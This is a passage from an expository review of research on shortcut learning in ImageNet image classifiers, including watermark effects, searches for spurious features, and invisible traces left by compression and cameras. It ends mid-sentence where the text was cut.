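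The Arabic text lowers accuracy almost three times as much as the Japanese text does, but it corrects only two carton images, compared with nine for the Japanese. Something other than the carton shortcut therefore causes most of the loss under the Arabic text, and it presumably contributes to the loss on ImageNet-W too. A band of meaningless strokes with the same density and contrast as the Chinese characters would have been a useful further control.

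The measured drop in accuracy also depends on the watermark's text. Li and colleagues chose the text for ImageNet-W partly because it had the largest effect on ResNet-50. The other six texts lowered that network's accuracy by 6.8 points on average, so the 26.7-point drop with the chosen text is not typical. The choice may also exaggerate the advantage of other models over ResNet-50, because a different text might lower their accuracy more.

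The Carton Gap is a cleaner measure of the carton shortcut, since covering a box with characters shouldn't make it easier to recognise. But it is coarse: each carton image is worth 2 points, and a gap of 40 points has a margin of sampling error of about 14 points either way. Small changes to the network can also shift the gap. After Li and colleagues retrained ResNet-50's last layer on ordinary images, its Carton Gap was 30 points instead of 40.

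They repeated the test on ImageNetV2, a newer set of test images that other researchers collected by imitating the original procedure. ResNet-50 lost 26.1 points, almost the same as before, but its Carton Gap was 70 points. ImageNetV2 has only ten carton images, so each is worth 10 points, and a 10-point difference between two models' Carton Gaps is weak evidence that one relies on the watermark more than the other. The average of 26.7 points is much more reliable, since every model in the main comparison had a positive gap.

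### Other classes and other scripts

Bykov and colleagues looked for the effect in all 1,000 classes, using 20 networks trained on ImageNet. They took 1,000 sample images from the dataset, removed two that already had Chinese watermarks, and made four versions of each of the remaining 998, one each with Chinese characters, Latin letters, Hindi characters and digits. Each watermark was a string of seven random symbols, drawn from the script's 20 most common characters or from the ten digits, and placed at a random position in the image.

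A network gives every image a score for every class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. For each class, Bykov and colleagues measured how well the score separates marked images from unmarked ones, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC). Leaving ties aside, this equals the probability that a randomly chosen marked image has a higher score than a randomly chosen unmarked one:

$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{marked}} > s_{\text{unmarked}})$$

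The AUC for "broom" is 0.5 if the watermark has no effect on the broom score. It is 1 if every marked image gets a higher score than every unmarked one, and 0 if every marked image gets a lower score. Sensitivity was also measured as the larger of the AUC and 1 − AUC, to count effects in both directions.

Chinese characters had a much stronger effect than the other three kinds of text. Latin letters, Hindi characters and digits most affected classes that naturally involve writing, such as "web site" and "book jacket". The classes affected by Chinese characters included "carton", "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", which have no special connection with text. A wholesaler might advertise all five products, so the watermarks on images of the other four may well have the same commercial origin as those on the cartons, though this is a guess based on the list of classes.

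Part of the difference between scripts could come from size. Bykov and colleagues used the same font size for all four, so seven Chinese characters take up nearly the full width of the image, while seven digits take up about half. But size can't explain why the Chinese characters raise the scores for brooms and safes. If the characters only hid more of the picture, there would be no reason for these particular scores to rise.

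Nearly all the networks had classes that were highly sensitive to Chinese characters. GoogLeNet, a network from 2014, had the most, with 285 of the 1,000 classes. The count includes classes whose scores fall when the characters appear, so it does not show that 285 classes have watermarks in their training images. Bykov and colleagues were the first to report classes with such score drops. The scores may fall because Chinese watermarks are rare in those classes, which makes a watermark evidence against them.

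A high AUC also doesn't mean that the network's answer changes. The score for "broom" can rise on nearly every marked image and still be far below the score for the object in the picture. Bykov and colleagues suggest that the many sensitive classes could explain the average loss of accuracy on ImageNet-W. That would account for some of the loss that "carton" answers don't explain. Counting the wrong answers on ImageNet-W by class would test this. If they are right, many of the wrong answers should be "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe".

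The evidence on safes suggests that a network can use the watermark without depending on it completely. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) examined the filters in a version of VGG-16, which are units that respond to particular patterns, and found some that responded to the watermark. The researchers switched off the 20 most relevant of these one after another and found that they helped the network to recognise safes but were not decisive. The network also used these filters for several other classes, in some cases perhaps legitimately, so the researchers warn that removing them altogether could do harm.

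The sensitivity can persist when developers adapt a network to a new task. Many developers keep all the layers of a network trained on ImageNet except the last, and train only a new last layer on their own images. Bykov and colleagues did this with DenseNet-161, another standard network, and Caltech-256, a dataset with 256 classes of object. Some of the new classes were highly sensitive to Chinese characters. Unless many Caltech-256 images have Chinese watermarks, training the new layer on them would not discourage it from using features that respond to those watermarks.

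As a remedy, they rank the features from the old layers by sensitivity to Chinese characters, leave out the most sensitive ones and train the new last layer on the rest. Leaving out 0.5% of the features, about 11 of some 2,200, greatly reduced the sensitivity of the new classes. They could leave out up to 10% without a significant loss of accuracy on Caltech-256, so the features that respond to watermarks either contributed little to that task or could be replaced by others. This result doesn't show how much the same features contribute to accuracy on ImageNet itself, where more of the classes have watermarks in their training images.

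### How much marking it takes

Over two-fifths of the training images of cartons have a watermark, but a smaller share can be enough to create a shortcut, as it was for the tagged horse pictures in PASCAL VOC. Anders and colleagues tested a smaller share on the handwritten digits of MNIST. They trained ten networks, one for each digit, with a distinctive colour added to a fifth of that digit's training images. Then they added the colour to every test image.

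Accuracy on the coloured test images fell below 30% for at least five of the ten networks, which tended to answer with the digit that had that colour in training. Two others seemed to have barely learned to link the colour with the digit. The share of marked images was the same for every network, so that share alone can't predict how much a network will depend on a mark. Each digit had its own colour, and some colours may have been easier to learn than others.

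On an ordinary test, where the colour appeared as often as it had in training, the networks scored only about 0.02 points higher than on test images without the colour. They were already right 98% to 99% of the time, so the shortcut could add little.

Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, took ImageNet photographs of horses and zebras, added watermarks to zebra pictures, and trained models with different amounts of marked images. They put each watermark in a random corner to make the test harder. Grouping heatmaps by similarity, as Anders and colleagues did, works well for a mark that is always in the centre, but it would split the heatmaps into several groups if the mark moved from corner to corner.

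Their own method also starts from heatmaps. A segmentation model marks out named regions of each picture, such as the mane, the hooves and the watermark. The method averages the heatmap over the pixels in each region, then over the pictures that contain that region. Pictures without a watermark don't count towards the watermark's average, so a rare watermark can still have a high average. In one of the resulting tables, the watermark averaged 0.0135, the mane 0.0051 and the hooves 0.0013. These are values per pixel, so a small watermark can rank above a mane that contributes more in total.

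Hinns and Martens report that the tables show models relying on the watermark even when only a small fraction of the pictures have one. They also found cases where this reliance barely affected accuracy, including on shifted tests. With zebras, this is probably because the stripes distinguish them from horses so well that a model can give weight to the watermark and still name an unmarked zebra correctly. A plain cardboard box has no feature as distinctive, which may be why the watermark changes so many answers for pictures of cartons.

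## Searches for shortcuts nobody had named

Adding a watermark to every image only tests for a shortcut that someone already knows about, so several groups have searched ImageNet classifiers for cues that nobody had suspected. Such a search needs a way to produce candidate cues and a person or program to judge which of them are shortcuts, so its results depend on how accurate that judgement is.

### Crowd workers and single units

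Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, took their candidates from the last layer before the output of a ResNet-50. Each of the layer's 2,048 units produces a number for every image, and the score for a class is a weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant. For each class, they calculated each unit's average contribution to the score by averaging its value over the training images that the network assigned to the class, then multiplying by its weight for that class. They kept the five units with the largest contributions. They used an adversarially trained network because earlier work had found that units in such networks often respond to things people can name.

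Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged each unit. They saw the five images that activated it most, heatmaps of the regions responsible, and copies of the images altered to activate the unit even more. The altered copies help when a heatmap is ambiguous. In one case the heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered copy indicated that the unit was responding to the wires. The workers then chose whether the unit responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. If most of them chose a separate object or the background, the unit counted as spurious.

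To save money, the study covered only 232 classes, the ones on which various models had their highest or lowest accuracy. The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 units to be spurious, and these belonged to 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five units were spurious, though people might also struggle to name a space bar without the keyboard around it.

Even a fairly reliable majority vote can produce many false alarms, because most of the units aren't spurious. If each worker is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of five is right 94% of the time, but about 61 of the 160 units labeled spurious would really be responding to the object. If each worker is right 90% of the time, the number falls to about 9. Real workers also make correlated mistakes, for instance when a heatmap misleads all five.

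Singla and Feizi also checked whether five images were enough to judge a unit by. For each spurious unit, they took the 65 images that activated it most from the class's training set, and showed workers the top five and the bottom five. For 152 of the 160 units (95%), most workers agreed that the heatmaps focused on the same thing in both groups. This supports the claim that each unit responds consistently to one cue, but they didn't test here whether the cue is part of the object.

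For example, they tested an ordinary ResNet-50 on images of the class "drake" (a male duck), and it labelled 95.4% of them correctly. Adding random noise to the regions that workers had judged spurious, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 points for each such feature. Noise on parts of the duck, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points.

They used noise instead of blacking out the regions because the network had not been trained on photographs with black patches. But patches of noise are unusual too, and may stand out more on smooth water than on feathers. Some of the drop could therefore come from the noise itself. Drakes also seem to be an extreme case. Across all classes, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on the spurious regions as from noise on the objects.

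### Bird feeders without hummingbirds

A picture of a drake still contains the drake after noise is added. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) tested cues more directly by finding photographs that show the cue without the object. They call a spurious feature harmful if it alone is enough to make a classifier predict the class.

They also started from the last layer of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, but they looked at combinations of units. For each class, they calculated how much every unit contributes to the class score in each training image. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, then finds the combinations along which these contributions vary most. The score $f_k(x)$ of class $k$ for image $x$ splits exactly into one part per component:

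$$f_k(x) = \sum_{l} \alpha_l^{(k)}(x) + \text{constant}$$

Here $\alpha_l^{(k)}(x)$ is the contribution of component $l$. A cue that appears in only some of a class's images makes the contributions vary, so it tends to get its own component. One of the components for "hummingbird" corresponded to bird feeders, which are visible in 15% of the training images of hummingbirds. Neuhaus and colleagues also looked at the top five single units for this class in Singla and Feizi's network. The five units responded to mostly the same images, and none picked out the feeder.

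A program next took the 128 components with the most variation in each class. For each component, it started from a plain grey image and changed the pixels to increase that component's contribution. This produces recognisable shapes if the network was adversarially trained, and meaningless noise otherwise. The image for the feeder component showed a feeder and no hummingbird. The program kept the ten components whose images made the network most confident of the class.

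A single machine-learning researcher judged the components by looking at these images together with training photographs and heatmaps. Each class took about 45 seconds, or 4.5 seconds per component, and the whole of ImageNet took 13 hours. The researcher marked 337 components as spurious. A second person checked only those components and rejected 15, which left 322 in 233 classes. This second check could catch false alarms but not missed shortcuts.

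The search also found different shortcuts from those in *Salient ImageNet*. Neuhaus and colleagues later selected 100 classes for a test set, and the *Salient ImageNet* method had found no spurious feature for 46 of them, even after it was extended to the rest of ImageNet. Some disagreement was likely because the two searches used different networks and examined different numbers of candidates, but a gap this large suggests that neither list is close to complete.

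To build the test set, the researchers sorted the nine million photographs in OpenImages, another public collection, by how strongly each activated a spurious component. For each of the 100 classes, two people picked 75 pictures that showed the cue but not the object. Classifiers labelled feeders "hummingbird", graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves "koala". They even labelled pictures of bees on a feeder "hummingbird", although "bee" is an ImageNet class. Three of the four networks that made these mistakes were trained normally, so the shortcuts weren't limited to the adversarially trained network used in the search.

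These photographs are better evidence than noise or heatmaps, because nobody has altered them and they don't contain the object. However, Neuhaus and colleagues kept a picture only if at least two of the four networks gave the wrong answer, so the set can show that feeders are sometimes enough to trigger "hummingbird" but can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

They compared networks by AUC, which for hummingbirds is the probability that a validation image of the bird gets a higher hummingbird score than a picture of a feeder alone. Averaged over the 100 classes, it was 0.85 for a ResNet-50 with ordinary training and 0.63 for the adversarially trained one. The selection favoured a low value for the latter, since its own components had been used to rank the pictures. But Singla and Feizi's adversarially trained network, which was not used in the selection, scored only 0.65. Adversarial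 training may weaken non-robust features, but it evidently doesn't stop a network from using a feeder. The lower AUCs may not mean that it makes the problem worse, since both adversarially trained networks have accuracies below 58%, and a network that is often unsure about real hummingbirds will have a lower AUC for that reason alone.

### What these shortcuts do to accuracy

In ImageNet's training images, hummingbird feeders appear only with hummingbirds, so a network that labels any image of a feeder "hummingbird" loses little or no accuracy on the validation set. Jets of water appear with both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, so networks label many fountains "fireboat". This shortcut raises accuracy on fireboats and lowers it on fountains.

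Neuhaus and colleagues also tried removing the effect of the shortcuts from trained networks. Since the class score is a sum of contributions, they could subtract the positive contribution of each spurious component and leave the rest unchanged. In the adversarially trained network, this raised the AUC from 0.63 to 0.76 and lowered ImageNet accuracy from 57.4% to 56.8%. Several of the new errors were in classes such as "balance beam" and "puck", where cropping often removes the object from the test image. The shortcuts had helped the network label images correctly when the object wasn't visible, which is the kind of gain we would expect from the best-classifier argument.

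They extended the method to ordinary networks by finding the combination of units that best matched each spurious component. Most of these networks lost no more than 0.1 points of accuracy, but the correction also removed little of their reliance on the shortcuts. The ordinary ResNet-50's AUC rose only from 0.851 to 0.860. The small loss of accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the shortcuts contributed little to accuracy.

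### When a program names the cue

Hinns and Martens automate part of the judging with counterfactual frequency tables. Like their averaged heatmaps, the tables use a segmentation model to name regions of an image, but the method then edits those regions one at a time, for example by blurring them or filling them with something else. It counts how often editing regions with a given name, such as "grass", changes the classifier's prediction. A person still has to read the table and decide whether grass is a legitimate cue.

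The count itself can't be wrong, because an edit either changes the answer or doesn't, but it covers only the kinds of region that the segmentation model can name. Models trained on COCO, a widely used collection of labelled scenes, recognise 133 kinds. Watermarks aren't among them, so a table built with such a model would miss the watermark on the cartons. Hinns and Martens suggest specialised segmentation models for such cases, but then someone has to suspect the cue in advance.

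### Pixels that mean nothing to people

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for the smallest part of an image that a classifier needs to classify it confidently. They started with images that Inception v3, a standard network with 77.2% accuracy, classified with at least 90% confidence. Their program masked the pixels in batches of 100, each time choosing the batch whose removal seemed likely to reduce confidence least. Once it had masked the whole image, it restored the batches in reverse order until confidence was back to 90%.

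On average, 9.1% of the image was enough. These pixels were scattered and often lay outside the object. For a pizza, they were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table, and for a traffic light they were in the sky. Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning that the classifier finds strong evidence for a class in regions that contain nothing meaningful to people.

Because many of the selected pixels are near the borders, they conclude that the network relies heavily on backgrounds. But the search method may partly explain where those pixels are. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, the same batch method also tended to select pixels near the edges, while a slower search that removed one pixel at a time mostly didn't. An image can contain many sufficient subsets of pixels, and finding one in the sky doesn't prove that the network made no use of the traffic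 light when it had the whole image.

The researchers relied on their own judgment that the pixels left in ImageNet pictures were meaningless, and tested people only on CIFAR-10. Four volunteers tried to classify 100 CIFAR-10 pictures with 5% of the pixels left. They got 19.2% right, compared with 10% for guessing and well over 90% for networks. With half the pixels left, the volunteers got 68.2% right. People might do better on ImageNet, because 9% of an ImageNet picture is about 8,000 pixels, while 5% of a CIFAR-10 picture is only about 50.

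High confidence on scattered pixels could also be a quirk of one network, since networks are often overconfident on strange inputs. To rule this out, Carter and colleagues reduced every training and validation image to the 10% of pixels most important to the first network's classifications, then trained new networks on the reduced images. New copies of Inception v3 reached 71.4% accuracy on the reduced validation images, less than 6 points below the original network on full images. If the pixels contained only the first network's quirks, the new networks should have learned nothing from them that worked on new images. Carter and colleagues take this as proof that the pixels carry real statistical signal, which any network trained on the dataset could learn.

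The problem with this argument is that the first network's answers determined which pixels to keep, in the validation images as well as the training images, so the choice of pixels can reveal its answer. The CIFAR-10 results suggest that this happened. A small network called ResNet20 scored 92.5% when trained on full pictures, but 94.9% when trained on the 5% of pixels chosen by a better network, ResNet18. Those pixels can't contain more information about the object than the whole picture does. The new networks most likely learned to read ResNet18's answers, which were right about 95% of the time, from the choice of pixels.

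A control with randomly chosen pixels avoids this problem. Inception v3 reached 64.5% on ImageNet when Carter and colleagues trained and tested it on a random 10% of each image's pixels. Very sparse pixels therefore contain real signal that carries over to new images. But random pixels cover the object as well as the background, and 10% of them is as many as in a complete picture of 95 by 95 pixels. People can recognise most things in a picture of that size, so the experiment doesn't show how much of ImageNet accuracy depends on patterns that people couldn't use.

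Carter and colleagues partly remedied this by blanking out a random fifth of the pixels in both training and testing. The networks then needed larger subsets of pixels to be confident. ResNet20's accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures fell by 1.5 points, but its accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted pictures rose by 6 points. One would expect this if the network had stopped relying on a useful but fragile cue, although blanking out pixels also removes some information about the object.

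### Searching by frequency

Pixels are only one way to divide up an image. The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of striped wave patterns, each with its own direction, spacing and strength. Widely spaced stripes (low frequencies) make up gradual changes such as a sky that gets paler towards the horizon, while closely spaced stripes (high frequencies) make up sharp edges and fine textures. Adding all the waves together restores the original image. A Fourier filter removes some of the waves before adding up the rest:

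$$\tilde{x} = F^{-1}\big(M \odot F(x)\big)$$

Here $F$ is the Fourier transform of image $x$, $F^{-1}$ reverses it, and $M$ is a mask that multiplies each frequency by 1 to keep it or 0 to remove it.

Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, searched for the small set of frequencies that best supports each class. There are too many possible sets to try them all, so they searched in six stages. First they divided the range of frequencies into large blocks and tried 500 masks, each keeping a random 60% of the blocks. For each class, they selected the masks that gave the smallest network errors on that class's training images. In the next stage, they divided the remaining frequencies into smaller blocks and again kept 60%. After six stages, $0.6^6 \approx 5\%$ of the frequencies remained. The search took about nine days for ResNet18, a small standard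 network, compared with an estimated 354 days for an older method that tests one frequency at a time.

No person judges the results. A class counts as having a shortcut if the network still recognises more than a chosen share of its test images after filtering. The number of such classes depends heavily on that share, as these counts for masks with about 5% of the frequencies show:

| Share of filtered images recognised | ResNet18 | ResNet50 | ViT-b | CCT |
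|---|---|---|---|---|
| more than 10% | 343 | 421 | 520 | 781 |
| more than 50% | 22 | 33 | 54 | 142 |
| more than 70% | 7 | 5 | 7 | 34 |
| more than 90% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

ViT-b and CCT are transformers, a newer design that relates distant parts of an image. About 5% of the frequencies is nearly enough for only a handful of classes. The search samples at random and can miss strong shortcuts, so the counts may be too low.

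The most striking of these is "window screen". ResNet18 correctly classifies 66% of the full images of window screens but 94% of the filtered ones, even though the filter removes most of the picture. A plausible reason is that the filter keeps the regular pattern of the mesh and removes whatever is visible through it. If so, the cue is hardly a shortcut in the sense of something foreign to the object, since the mesh is the defining feature of a window screen. A human judge might well have rejected this example.

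The automatic test could also be wrong because it counts how many pictures of window screens the network recognises, but not how many pictures of other things it would call "window screen" after the same filtering. A filter that leaves only a few frequencies can itself create stripes or grids, and the search would favour a mask that makes any picture look like a screen.

A smaller experiment gives some reason to worry about this. Wang and colleagues trained ResNet18 on ten ImageNet classes, including Siamese cats, and tested it on cartoons, paintings and other renditions of tabby cats, counting "Siamese cat" as the right answer. The network gave that answer for 27% of the unfiltered pictures and 89% of the filtered ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that the renditions contain the shortcut, but the filter itself might have introduced it. Applying the same filter to pictures of trucks and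 aeroplanes would help distinguish these explanations.

### Shifted tests that keep the shortcut

Wang and colleagues then compared classes with and without frequency shortcuts on several test sets. The networks were more accurate on the shortcut classes in the ordinary ImageNet test images and in ImageNetV2, a newer set collected by the original procedure. They were also more accurate on these classes in ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur, fog and similar corruptions to ImageNet test images. The advantage disappeared on sketches. On ImageNet-R, which has paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions of 200 of the classes, the networks were less accurate on the shortcut classes than on the rest.

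Classes with a distinctive pattern may simply be easier, so the better results on photographs don't prove that the shortcuts caused them. But those classes should then be easier in paintings too, so the reversal on ImageNet-R supports the idea that the networks depend on something paintings lack. Wang and colleagues identify it mainly as texture, which corrupted photographs largely keep and drawings often replace.

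Their comparison of CCT and ResNet50 shows that accuracy on corrupted images can be a misleading measure of how free a network is from shortcuts. The two networks have nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet, 80.6% and 80.1%. CCT has far more classes with frequency shortcuts, yet it scores 57.7% on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C, almost 9 points more than ResNet50. The networks differ in other ways, so the shortcuts may not explain the gap.

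A shifted test can expose a shortcut only if it breaks the link between the shortcut and the label. Fog or blur makes a photograph of a hummingbird harder to classify, but any feeder in the picture still indicates the correct label. Neuhaus and colleagues' pictures of empty feeders break that link, but they had to discover the feeder shortcut before they could collect the pictures. A model can therefore score high on ImageNetV2 or ImageNet-C while relying heavily on any shortcut that remains in those images, including ones that no search has found yet.

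## Experiments with traces people cannot see

The searches described so far can't show that networks use patterns invisible to people, because a picture with most of its pixels or frequencies removed still contains parts of the object. Planting invisible patterns in the training images tests this more directly, because the experimenter controls which label goes with each pattern. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) did this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, using images whose labels all look wrong to people. Networks trained on these images could still classify ordinary photographs.

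### Training on labels that look wrong

The experiment concerns non-robust features, such as the weak features in the model of Tsipras and colleagues. For two classes with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number is a useful but non-robust feature if small changes $\delta$ can reverse its average agreement with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] > 0 \quad \text{but} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\right] < 0$$

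To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues first trained an ordinary ResNet-50. For each training image, they picked a new class $t$ and searched for a slightly altered image that the network would assign to $t$:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\min_{\|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon} L(x', t)$$

Here $L$ measures the network's error when $t$ counts as the right answer, and $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the change. Spread evenly over the image, the largest allowed change shifts each colour value by about 2 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The researchers then gave the altered image the label $t$, so a person sees an ordinary dog labelled "cat".

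They trained a new network on the altered images alone and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels. They picked the new classes at random in one version of the experiment, and in the other they labeled every image with the class after its own in the list.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
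| Altered, labels shifted by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule is the harder test, because a network that learns from the visible objects will now give wrong answers. If every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", for example, such a network will call a dog in the test set "cat". The correct answers must come from patterns that the alterations added. Those patterns must also occur in unaltered photographs, since the network classifies such photographs correctly.

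Dogs make up 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes that Ilyas and colleagues merged into the nine groups of Restricted ImageNet, so always answering "dog" would score 58% if the test images keep those proportions. But training on the altered images doesn't favour that answer. With random labels, all nine groups are equally common. The fixed rule labels dog images as the next group, which makes that group's label the most common.

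They also trained five network designs on images altered to fool a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by such images, which suggests that different designs pick up many of the same patterns.

These results show that non-robust features are enough for fairly good accuracy on coarse categories. They don't show how much accuracy a network would lose without them, since visible features might identify most of the same images. In an experiment that comes closer to measuring this loss, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt every CIFAR-10 training image so that it mainly contained features used by an adversarially trained network, which depends much less on non-robust features. For each one, they started from an unrelated picture and altered it until the network's last layer before the output gave nearly the same numbers as for the original.

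An ordinary network trained on the rebuilt images scored 85.4% on ordinary test images, about 10 points below the usual 95.3%. Rebuilding the images with an ordinary network instead should have kept everything that such a network uses, but accuracy was still only 87.7%. The rebuilding itself therefore probably accounts for most of the loss. The remaining 2 points or so are a rough estimate of how much the non-robust features added to accuracy, and they apply only to ten easy classes.

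### The replies in Distill

The online journal Distill published several replies, and Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) answered them in *Discussion and Author Responses*. One reply, Gabriel Goh's *Robust Feature Leakage*, concerns the version with random labels. Suppose a visible feature equals $+1$ for cats and $-1$ for dogs. A change of 0.1 can't make a dog look like a cat, but it can move every image labeled "cat" slightly towards the cat side. Because the labels are otherwise random, a network can learn from even this small difference, and it would then have learned a visible feature.

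Engstrom and colleagues accept this but point out that the fixed rule guards against it. Under that rule, the visible features agree strongly with the wrong class, so a slight shift towards the new label can't outweigh them. The lower accuracies, 43.7% and 64.4%, are therefore the safer evidence for invisible patterns.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some invisible changes to images teach a network nothing about the classes. He looked for changes that fool one network while ten others, trained on the same CIFAR-10 images, still give the right answer. These changes fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% or 1.7% of the time, depending on how he limited their size, compared with 52.1% or 82.5% for changes made with the standard method.

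He then repeated the experiment with the fixed rule. Networks trained on his altered images scored below 3% on ordinary test images, but between 70% and 76% if the next class counted as the right answer, because they had learned the visible objects under the wrong names. Engstrom and colleagues reply that they meant only that some adversarial changes work through useful features, not that all do.

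Engstrom and colleagues also claimed that their networks followed the invisible patterns more than the visible objects. Nakkiran's figures for the standard method support this only in part. With one limit on the changes, his networks gave the correct class for 33.2% of test images and the shifted class for 27.3%, which fits the claim. With the other limit, the figures were 23.7% and 40.4%, so the visible objects had more influence. Which kind of feature dominates evidently depends on how the experimenter makes the changes.

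Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network on a completely mislabelled set of unaltered images, and it too could classify ordinary test images. He treats the original experiment as a special case of learning from a model's errors. Engstrom and colleagues explain how this could work. A moderately accurate network that associates green backgrounds with frogs might label a horse on grass "frog", and a new network could learn the same association from that label. A green background is easy to see, so good accuracy after training on wrong labels doesn't prove that the useful patterns were invisible. The evidence for invisibility is the small size of the changes and the fixed rule.

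*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) reproduced the main result, again finding good test accuracy after training on the seemingly mislabelled images. It also describes a separate class of "adversarial bugs" that don't directly use features people cannot see.

None of this work identifies the patterns. Some could be details of fur or feathers that are too faint for people to notice but still belong to the animal. Traces left by cameras and image files are easier to judge because they clearly don't belong to the object.

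### Reading the camera and the compression

An encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called its representation, which other programs can use to classify or search for images. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 encoders for traces left by image processing and by the camera. Eleven had learned from ImageNet labels. Twelve were self-supervised, meaning they had learned without labels, by comparing differently altered copies of images. The other 24 were vision-language encoders such as CLIP, which learn to match pictures with captions.

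One of the traces comes from JPEG compression, which makes image files smaller by discarding fine detail. A quality setting controls how much detail is lost, and another setting, chroma subsampling, determines whether colour is stored more coarsely than brightness. Ramos and colleagues recompressed each ImageNet training image with one of six combinations of these settings, chosen at random. They left each encoder unchanged and trained a linear classifier to identify the combination from the encoder's representation of the image. The classifier was right more than 80% of the time with some of the vision-language encoders, compared with about 17% for guessing. Sharpening and resizing were also easy to identify from these encoders. The traces were generally hardest to identify from self-supervised encoders.

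Camera settings are harder to test because they correlate with subject matter. Someone photographing birds tends to use a long lens, so a classifier could predict the lens from the bird. Ramos and colleagues therefore covered the central 95% of each photograph, leaving only a thin frame, and checked that encoders could no longer recognise ImageNet objects from it. They also made sure that no photographer's pictures appeared in both the training set and the test set.

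After the paper appeared at the ICCV conference in 2025, the researchers revised this control. They now crop the images the same way for every encoder and then cover the centre, so all the encoders receive the same frame.

Even from the frame alone, a linear classifier could identify the camera's maker more accurately than chance (11.1% with nine makers). Its accuracy was above 20% for every vision-language encoder and above 30% for some. Accuracy was higher when the whole photograph was visible, as one would expect if subject matter helps. The control isn't perfect, because a thin frame can still be dark or bright, and brightness is a visible clue to settings such as exposure time, though a less obvious one to the maker.

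### When traces match or mismatch the label

A representation can contain a trace that doesn't affect classification. To test for an effect, Ramos and colleagues classified each test image according to the ten ImageNet training images with the most similar representations. In a favourable arrangement, training images of the correct class had the same compression setting as the test image, and all other training images had a different one. In an unfavourable arrangement, the training images of the wrong classes had the same setting as the test image.

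For many encoders, accuracy rose in the favourable arrangement and fell in the unfavourable one. Compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing. Vision-language encoders were the most sensitive and self-supervised ones the least. When every training image had a different setting from the test image, accuracy was usually only slightly below normal. A mismatch therefore does little harm unless it favours some classes over others, so a standard robustness test that recompresses all the test images would miss most of the effect.

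These arrangements are extreme, because the experimenter has to know each test image's correct label to construct them. Even so, their effect on an ordinary ImageNet classifier is modest. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 classes. The model's accuracy differed between the two arrangements by 2.7 points for compression and 4.2 points for resizing.

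Cameras can have a larger effect on some encoders. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. They gave an encoder one photograph and tested whether it rated the partner as more similar than any of the other photographs. Some encoders nearly always found the partner when the other photographs came from the partner's type of camera, but found it less than 85% of the time when they came from the first photograph's type. When these searches failed, the encoder had rated a different scene from the same type of camera as more similar than the same scene from the other type. Smartphones and older cameras may also differ in colour and contrast, so part of this effect could come from differences that people can see.

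### Compression and labels in ImageNet

Ramos and colleagues couldn't say why encoders retain these traces. Stojnić and colleagues propose that the traces are shortcuts: if some classes tend to have certain compression settings, a network can use the settings to predict the class. To measure this association in ImageNet, they use Cramér's V, a standard statistic for two variables that each consist of categories:

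$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n\,(k-1)}}, \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_{i,j} \frac{(O_{ij}-E_{ij})^2}{E_{ij}}$$

Here, $O_{ij}$ is the number of images of class $i$ with compression setting $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the number we would expect if class and setting were unrelated. The total number of images is $n$, and $k$ is the smaller of the number of classes and the number of settings. When there are more classes than settings, $V$ is 1 if the class determines the setting and close to 0 if the two are unrelated.

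Stojnić and colleagues found a value of 0.047 for ImageNet-1k and 0.067 for ImageNet-21k, the larger collection with about 21,000 classes and 14 million images. Both values are low, and part of each is probably due to chance. Even unrelated variables give a value of about $\sqrt{(\text{classes}-1)/n}$, because actual counts never match the expected ones exactly. That is 0.028 for ImageNet-1k and about 0.039 for ImageNet-21k. If the published values include this chance component, removing it leaves an association of about 0.038 and 0.054. ImageNet-21k still has the stronger association, but the difference is smaller.

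Stojnić and colleagues then compared networks of four designs, each trained on one of the two collections. The networks trained on ImageNet-21k revealed more about compression and cameras, and the favourable and unfavourable arrangements affected them more. The shortcut explanation predicts these results, but they are weak evidence for it because ImageNet-21k also has roughly ten times as many images and twenty times as many classes, many of them more specific. Networks may need more small detail to separate these classes, and compression leaves its traces in small detail. The training methods also differed slightly, as the researchers acknowledge.

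### Planting a stronger association

Their main experiment avoids these problems by using the same photographs throughout and changing only the association. It works as follows:

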